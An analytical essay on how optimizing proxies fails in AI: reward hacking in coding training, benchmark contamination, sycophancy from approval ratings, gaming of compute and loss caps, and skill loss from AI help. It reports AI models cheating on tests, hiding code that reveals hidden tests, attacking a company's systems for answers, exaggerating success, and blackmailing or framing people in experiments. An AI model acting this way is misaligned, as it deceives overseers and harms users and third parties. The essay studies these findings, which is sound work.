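The company initially uses only 4 of its 10 units of effort, so it can expand both activities. The proxy and the value rise together from (2, 2) to (5, 5), and an analyst who tested the proxy on data from this period would find an excellent correlation. After that, each additional unit of throughput takes a unit of effort away from checking. At (8, 2), the proxy is 60% higher than at (5, 5), but value has fallen from 25 to 16. At (10, 0), the company produces as many reports as it can, and all of them are worthless.

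The decline is easy to miss at first. At (8, 2) the work is still worth four times as much as at the start, so a manager who compares this year with the first year will see a success. The manager would have to compare it with (5, 5) to see the loss.

More resources don't solve the problem. If a better AI model doubled the available effort to 20, the company could reach (10, 10) and a value of 100. But if the company continued to maximize throughput, it would end up at (20, 0), and value would again be zero. The theorem can mislead because it assumes that attributes always compete. A tool that catches errors as it writes can improve both throughput and checking. In practice, companies often have room for improvements like that, and the theorem describes what happens once they have used them up.

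Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. For example, nobody would mind if the reports lost their decorative borders. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Continued optimization of any incomplete proxy will then push people's welfare below any given level. In the reports example, value can't fall below zero, but it could if unchecked reports led customers to make dangerous decisions.

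### When a proxy survives

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that not all proxies become harmful and that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce what people care about. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

Weak pressure helps most when the measure is incomplete. The reports company could have safely rewarded throughput as long as it had spare effort. Amazon's weekly target for AI use also put little pressure on developers.

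A proxy also lasts longer if it is hard to raise without achieving the goal. A developer can increase the number of code changes by splitting one change into five, but has to fix a program to stop it from crashing on a given input. Accurate proxies last longer for the same reason. Software that checks mathematical proofs almost never accepts a false one, so a model that maximizes accepted proofs will produce correct mathematics. The theorems may still interest nobody, because the checker only tests whether the proofs are correct.

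A proxy's past correlation with its target is weak evidence that the two will stay correlated once the proxy is optimized. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends validating a proxy under the pressures it will face. A company could attach a bonus to its measure in a few teams and have outsiders judge the quality of those teams' work before and after. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a related point about algorithms tested on fixed data, which can't show how a deployed system changes its users' behaviour. For example, customers who learn that a support system closes tickets quickly may start opening three for each problem.

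### Testing the remedies

Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is inherent in metrics. A remedy should therefore count as a success if the damage it prevents outweighs its drawbacks. Four common remedies can be applied to the examples above.

Early stopping means optimizing the proxy only until it stops helping. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of AI models for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window. A value close to 1 means the two still move together, and a drift towards zero or below is a warning. For the reports company, the correlation would be close to 1 on the way to (5, 5) and strongly negative afterwards, so the warning would come in time to stop.

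But someone has to know the true value of at least a sample of the work, and a company that could measure this cheaply wouldn't need a proxy. The warning can also be false. Scores among the support desk's highest-scoring versions differ largely by luck, so the correlation falls even though picking the highest is still right. Stopping early also doesn't lead to a better path than the one taken by optimizing the proxy. If the reports company had increased only throughput from the start, value would have peaked at 16, at (8, 2), instead of reaching 25.

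Minimum levels protect goods that the proxy omits. If the reports company requires at least 4 units of checking, maximizing throughput leads to (6, 4), with a value of 24. The minimum doesn't have to be exactly right, because anything from 3 to 7 keeps the value at 21 or more. For a good that people can name and measure, this is probably the best remedy of the four. But the minimum is itself a measure. If the company counts hours of checking, a bored employee can meet the minimum by clicking "approve" for hours. Minimums also don't protect goods that nobody thought to list, such as the training of junior staff.

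Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more general rule that holds every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then real. Starting from (2, 2), the company would stop at (8, 2), which is safe but well short of the best result. They acknowledge it is hard to make a system leave a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged.

Hidden audits examine a random sample of work without announcing which pieces. If an employee gains $10 by skipping a check and auditors look at 5% of the reports, the penalty for getting caught must exceed $200 to make skipping unprofitable. Audits also catch honest errors. When the support desk retests its 80% version on new tickets, the score will probably drop to about 70%, and a close look at any of the 100% versions should expose the logging bug. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the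 test. But auditors need their own standard, and people who learn it can work to that instead, for example by signing every report without checking it when the audit looks only for signatures.

Revising the measure means rewarding whatever is most neglected at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalize this by comparing how much value one more unit of the shared resource would add if it went to each attribute. At (8, 2), another unit of checking adds 8 to the value of the reports, while another unit of throughput adds only 2. The company should therefore reward checking until it gets back to (5, 5), where another unit of either adds the same value. If it reacts too slowly, it will overshoot to (2, 8), where too few reports come out and the value is again 16.

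They prove that small steps of this kind improve matters, provided that the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people revise its objective. If the system might waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The people revising the objective must also know what currently matters most, which is easier in a company with two activities than in a country with thousands. Neither the system nor the staff can be allowed to interfere with the revisions, and staff whose bonuses depend on throughput have an obvious reason to defend the current measure.

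## What happens when models are trained on scored tasks?

Amazon's employees could choose to ignore a token ranking, but in reinforcement learning, developers use a model's score to change the model itself. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup for programming tasks, in which the model receives a copy of a project's code and a description of a bug, and earns a reward if its fix passes hidden tests.

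In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely to recur, depending on its

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and each scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts pass, each has an advantage of 1.73. Training reinforces both equally, even if one repaired the fault and the other made the program quit before the tests could run. On a harder task, every honest attempt might fail and only one that cheats might pass. Its advantage would be 2.65, and training would reinforce only that attempt. Hard tasks can therefore teach cheating most strongly, provided the model finds a way to cheat.

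Developers can train a model this way on any work for which someone can write a task and a grader, and companies now sell these "environments". TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) describes start-ups that build simulated workplaces for AI laboratories. It cites a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

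GDPval's professional tasks have the same components, but an expert needs over an hour to compare two pieces of work. Grading eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take more than 8,000 hours of expert time, so developers need automatic tests or an AI judge, which favours work that is easy to check.

### Tests passed and work accepted

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with a fuller review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

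Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. This suggests that the code was still useful, since writing it from scratch would have taken much longer. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger review by four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They judged 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

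The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a 34% approval rate would be adjusted to 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the original bug.

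The models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. The newest model included was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may be quite different for current models.

Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' judgement into a benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Maintainers write the tasks and list the conditions a change must meet before they would accept it. A solution that fails any condition scores zero, and one that meets them all earns points for quality. The grader checks that the model changed only what it needed to, and an AI judge assesses style. The model's own tests must fail on the original, faulty code, since a test that passes there would not have caught the fault.

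Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass it with a wrong solution. This directly tests how well a proxy works when someone tries to game it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has 43% more of these mandatory conditions. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request didn't mention.

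| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Acceptable solutions can lose points for quality, so the share of acceptable solutions is at least as high as the score and probably higher.

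The standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply day to day. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. In one task Lu and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8's code printed exactly the right messages but failed because it could have gone wrong if someone later changed how warnings work. Many maintainers would object to such code, but some would probably accept it.

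### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create. Its engineers had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those they audited. Some tests required a specific function name that the request didn't mention, and others checked for features that weren't requested.

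That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had already scored 80.9%.

Models can pass a flawed test if they have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the request didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original problems or solutions. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for retiring the benchmark, since leaked answers can make rivals look better, but OpenAI's evidence of leaks includes its own model.

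OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so a model with 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those have tests so lax that an incomplete repair can pass.

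Models can also look answers up. The coding company Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and an AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out (cited in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Such a success is poor evidence that the model could solve a new problem, though an employer might be glad to have an engineer who finds an existing fix.

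### How often models cheat

Measured rates of reward hacking range from 0% to 95% and depend heavily on the task. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. But according to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly newer model, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the coding benchmark MirrorCode. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by secureainow, reports that 16% of AI agents' successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

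Cheating can make a capability measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. METR estimates the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, but does not trust either estimate.

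Asking a model not to cheat doesn't help much. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR experiment on a task in which a model cheated 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. When METR instead asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, it cheated 95% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents one set of tests they could see and withheld another that combined the same features. Every model could pass essentially all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results grew with task complexity but was smaller for stronger models. Cursor found more cheating among stronger models, except for OpenAI's GPT models.

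Both results could be right. A stronger model can solve tasks that a weaker one could pass only by cheating, so it cheats less on any given task. But developers then give it harder tasks, where honest attempts fail again. Thaman's results fit this explanation, since some models that behaved well on standard tasks cheated on harder versions of them.

Reward hacking also occurs outside tests, and the damage can go well beyond a misleading score. Rogero cites the research group Transluce, which analyzed real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of sessions contained a severe case. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to a test.

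### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might become less trustworthy in general. Anthropic found in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then put these models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking securities law.

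Misbehaviour in these situations rose at about the point in training when the model began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. The researchers repeated the training with a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that hadn't. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour comes partly from the model learning that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

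The remedy is not fully reliable. Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit when it tested different models. Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare the model by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents.

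In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether good character protects a model from learning to cheat. They trained the small model gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation, and then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. In the model that skipped the rules training, the coding training raised the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the rules also learned to cheat on these tasks, and automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the other model's.

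The rules did have some lasting effect. On short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it contained phrases like "grateful", the models trained on the rules still cheated less than the original model. So cheating doesn't always spread, even to other scored tasks.

These experiments show that cheating can spread, but they used relatively weak models and training designed to reward cheating. They don't show how much it spreads in commercial training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 takes actions users didn't ask for more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still rarely. Reward hacking during training might be a cause, but so might a general effort to make the model more persistent.

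### Training on users' approval

When no test can check an answer, developers often ask people whether they liked it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update led the model to flatter users, agree with them too readily, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update made ChatGPT more flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so a model can earn approval without being more helpful.

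OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the model.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, let some users try new versions early, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the numbers looked good. The last change matters most, because a test for flattery would not catch other problems that nobody had thought to measure.

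### Choosing the best of 27

Developers can also optimize a score without training on it, by testing many versions and publishing the best. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which visitors vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models.

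As with the support desk's 1,000 versions, the top score is partly luck. If all 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A competitor that submits only one version doesn't get this advantage.

Real differences between versions of a model can also mislead. Meta announced Llama 4 with a second-place ranking, based on visitors' votes, for an experimental version tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The votes had rewarded a chatty style that many users would not get.

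Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which developers can use to train models to suit its voters' tastes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with both companies. The Arena's operators disputed the paper's conclusions and argued that it isn't unfair for one developer to submit more model versions than another.

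### Better graders or better cheating?

This evidence could mean that the problem is temporary. Graders used to check only whether code ran, and FrontierCode now checks much of what maintainers care about. Better models can also help identify broken tasks, as OpenAI found when it used AI agents to look for them. METR thinks the gap between tests and real usefulness is less likely to be a lasting obstacle if AI judges can reliably grade work that tests can't. When Jose and Stastny fixed the flaws in their programming tests, the same training no longer taught the model to cheat.

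Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training on human feedback, was much more pessimistic in Toronto in November 2026. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. On this view, a stricter grader removes the crude tricks and leaves those that are harder to detect. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

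Rising scores on FrontierCode can't show which reading is right, because both predict them. A better test would be to repeat METR's maintainer review with each new generation of models, using new problems and graders that developers have never used in training. The gap between test scores and acceptance should shrink if the optimists are right, including on the hardest tasks each model can manage. If Christiano is right, it should widen, and maintainers should find more faults months after accepting the work.

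Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety group, on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. The researchers taught each version that users wanted one thing and the grader rewarded another, then observed which it followed. Versions from later in training favoured the grader more. This supports Christiano's account of what training teaches, although o3 is now an old model. If newer models follow the user more as their training continues, that would be good evidence against his account.

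A fall in detected cheating would be harder to interpret. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible problems, because the models might have learned to hide them. Developers could test their monitors by planting known examples of cheating among ordinary work and measuring how many the monitors miss. But people have to invent those examples, so a monitor could catch all of them and still miss tricks that only a model has thought of.

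## Does a cap on a capability measure fail in the same way as a target?

A company that wants a high score on a measure may look for ways to inflate it, while a company that has to keep the measure under a limit will look for improvements that don't raise it. If a law limited the number of parameters in an AI model, for example, developers would put more work into training small models well.

### Compute thresholds

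Governments have so far set their thresholds mainly in training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Developers may exceed these thresholds, but the extra safety duties that follow give them a reason not to. Compute suits lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run.

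The thresholds weaken as software improves. Ho and colleagues' rough estimate is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

Something like this has already happened. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. The disclosure isn't evidence that Anthropic was trying to avoid the laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run. Since June Anthropic has called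 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, this tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress.

Developers can also improve a model after training it. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing the software around the model, without more training compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But much of it goes into experiments and generating training data, which a compute count for a single training run can leave out.

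### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different measure on November 22. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and gives a probability to each token that could come next. The calculation uses only the probability of the token that actually follows, "chocolate". Over a whole text,

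loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

where *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct one. A model that always gave the correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92. At 50% the loss would be 0.69.

Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code held out of their training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732 in November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

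Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method that Pachocki expects to become less reliable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage, which leaves open where the first limit should be.

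For this purpose, loss has the advantage that it summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a drop in loss may be an early sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

Pachocki also names four weaknesses, listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Loss figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. A given loss doesn't show which dangerous tasks a model can do. Progress outside pretraining doesn't affect the loss. And nobody knows how low loss can go, since some text is impossible to predict.

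Laboratories are hard to compare partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 900 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses are 0.90 and 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's would look closer to any common limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. They seem to be right, because dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same result.

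The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different concern, that the recent acceleration might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its sample is small. Newer models also train with more emphasis on code, which could lower their loss on code without making them better at other things. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other data, and found that the choice of data made little difference.

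### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and arguing against using loss alone as a limit. His first objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. The index in this table is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so loss figures are comparable only between models from the same company.

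| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

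These examples come from a period when pretraining was improving slowly. Anthropic's figures for 2026 fit Pachocki's case better. Between Claude Fable 5, released in June, and an unreleased model from November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven Anthropic models from these months, and when the models are ranked by loss, only one neighbouring pair is out of order on the index. But Anthropic was presumably improving its reinforcement learning over the same months, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

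Ivanov tried to separate the two, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its loss before later training. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year. So about 52% of the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in loss.

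Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading laboratories. If it does, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Under a real cap, developers would move people and chips into later training, which could speed up the half of progress that comes from it. But later training might run out of easy gains if the underlying models stopped improving. Open-weight developers can also learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, and a cap on everyone would reduce that help.

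### Making loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could deliberately raise its model's pretraining loss while giving up almost nothing. It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Customers would have no reason to complain, because they don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

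Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. A milder version would also raise the loss. If OpenAI's November model gave a probability of one in a billion to one correct token in every hundred, its loss would rise from 0.732 to about 0.93, worse than GPT-4o's, even though it predicted the other 99 as well as before.

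An auditor would easily notice either trick by looking at which tokens the model got wrong. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. They worry more about cases where nobody can tell whether the developer is cheating. For instance, a company might have good technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, and this could raise the loss on the official test.

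In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls loss very easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim accepts that a developer could sabotage its score on a known dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

### Would developers move to something riskier?

The third objection is that a cap would push developers toward reinforcement learning. If they couldn't improve pretraining, Kaplan expects they would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper models. They might also move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where it wouldn't affect the official measure. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a model can learn to chase scores from a scoring mistake in just one of them.

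Kaplan's evidence is an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training in the same period. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The audit compares models of different sizes, so it supports the claim that stronger pretraining helps. But it can't show that more reinforcement learning makes a model worse, because it doesn't compare different amounts of it on the same model.

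Stronger pretraining also has a drawback, which Kaplan acknowledges. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too, and thinks limiting only pretraining would be more dangerous. Neither company has published an experiment that settles this. Either could test it by applying enough reinforcement learning to a large pretrained model and a small one to bring both to the same index score, then checking which behaves worse.

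### The case for an imperfect cap

Larsen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still favour a cap. They consider a simple version in which no developer trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think today's pretrained models may be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. They see this risk as a reason to add further limits.

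Their other main worry is that unused progress would build up. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that their companies weren't allowed to use in full. If software improves sixfold a year and the cap lasts a year, a developer that then broke the cap could immediately train a model with six times the effective compute. Someone could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods too. They note that almost any way of slowing AI has this problem, and that a delay can still be worthwhile if the extra time outweighs the faster progress later.

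Their support also depends on a reasonable third party to judge whether developers comply, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't provide. They expect that such a judge would catch the worst manipulation and that the rules could improve over time.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting in "embedded evaluators", outside testers with access similar to an employee's, who could examine models before release.

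### How caps differ from targets

Gaming a target pushes the measurement above the true value, while gaming a cap pushes it below. Luck can cause the same errors when a version is chosen by its score. The support desk that picked the best of 1,000 versions overestimated how good that version was. A developer that trained several versions and submitted the one with the weakest score would probably have a model more capable than its score indicated.

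The same measure can therefore work well as a target and badly as a cap. As long as the test text stays out of the training data, a developer can lower a model's loss on unseen text only by making it predict better. A cap would require the loss to stay above a set level, which is easy to meet because anyone can make a model predict worse. A cap on training compute has a different weakness, because a developer can honestly use less compute each year and still build a more capable model.

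A cap on a capability index measured after training is probably harder to evade. As Kaplan argues, a developer that lowers its score must either sell a worse product or lie about the result. That protection is weaker for a model used only internally, because the company has no customers to lose. Scores also depend on the software around a model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a developer near the limit could run the test with simpler software than its own staff use. Even the scores in Kaplan's published comparison aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

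Caps and targets also differ when they only partly work. A badly gamed target can leave a company worse off than having no target, as when staff waste tokens to climb a ranking. An imperfect cap still slows the part of progress it covers, so it is usually better than no cap if the aim is to slow down. It can do harm if people trust it too much or if it pushes developers toward a more dangerous method. Kaplan's third objection is therefore the most important of the three for deciding whether to adopt a cap on loss, though it has the least evidence.

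## What does AI use cost people that an output count leaves out?

Even if nobody gamed it, a count of completed tasks would leave out how AI use affected the people who handed over the work and others who had no part in it. Researchers have measured several of these effects, with mixed results.

### Finishing without learning

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. The study gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

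The AI group learned less, scoring 4.15 points lower on average out of 27, and was not significantly faster. But everyone in it finished both tasks within the 35-minute limit, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task. A count of finished tasks would therefore put the AI group 8% ahead, with 52 to the other group's 48.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Finding faults is also the skill someone needs to check an AI's code.

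Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who used it only to write code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the seven might have learned more however they used the assistant.

Two later experiments instead tested how well people understand code that AI wrote for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a browser game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users were faster and more accurate but did much worse on questions about their own code. They also reported understanding it less well, but still preferred the agent because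 it was quick and easy.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 35 students, academics and developers to write one small piece of code by hand and another with AI. The experimenter then planted four errors in each piece for the participants to find.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s |
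| Time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% |

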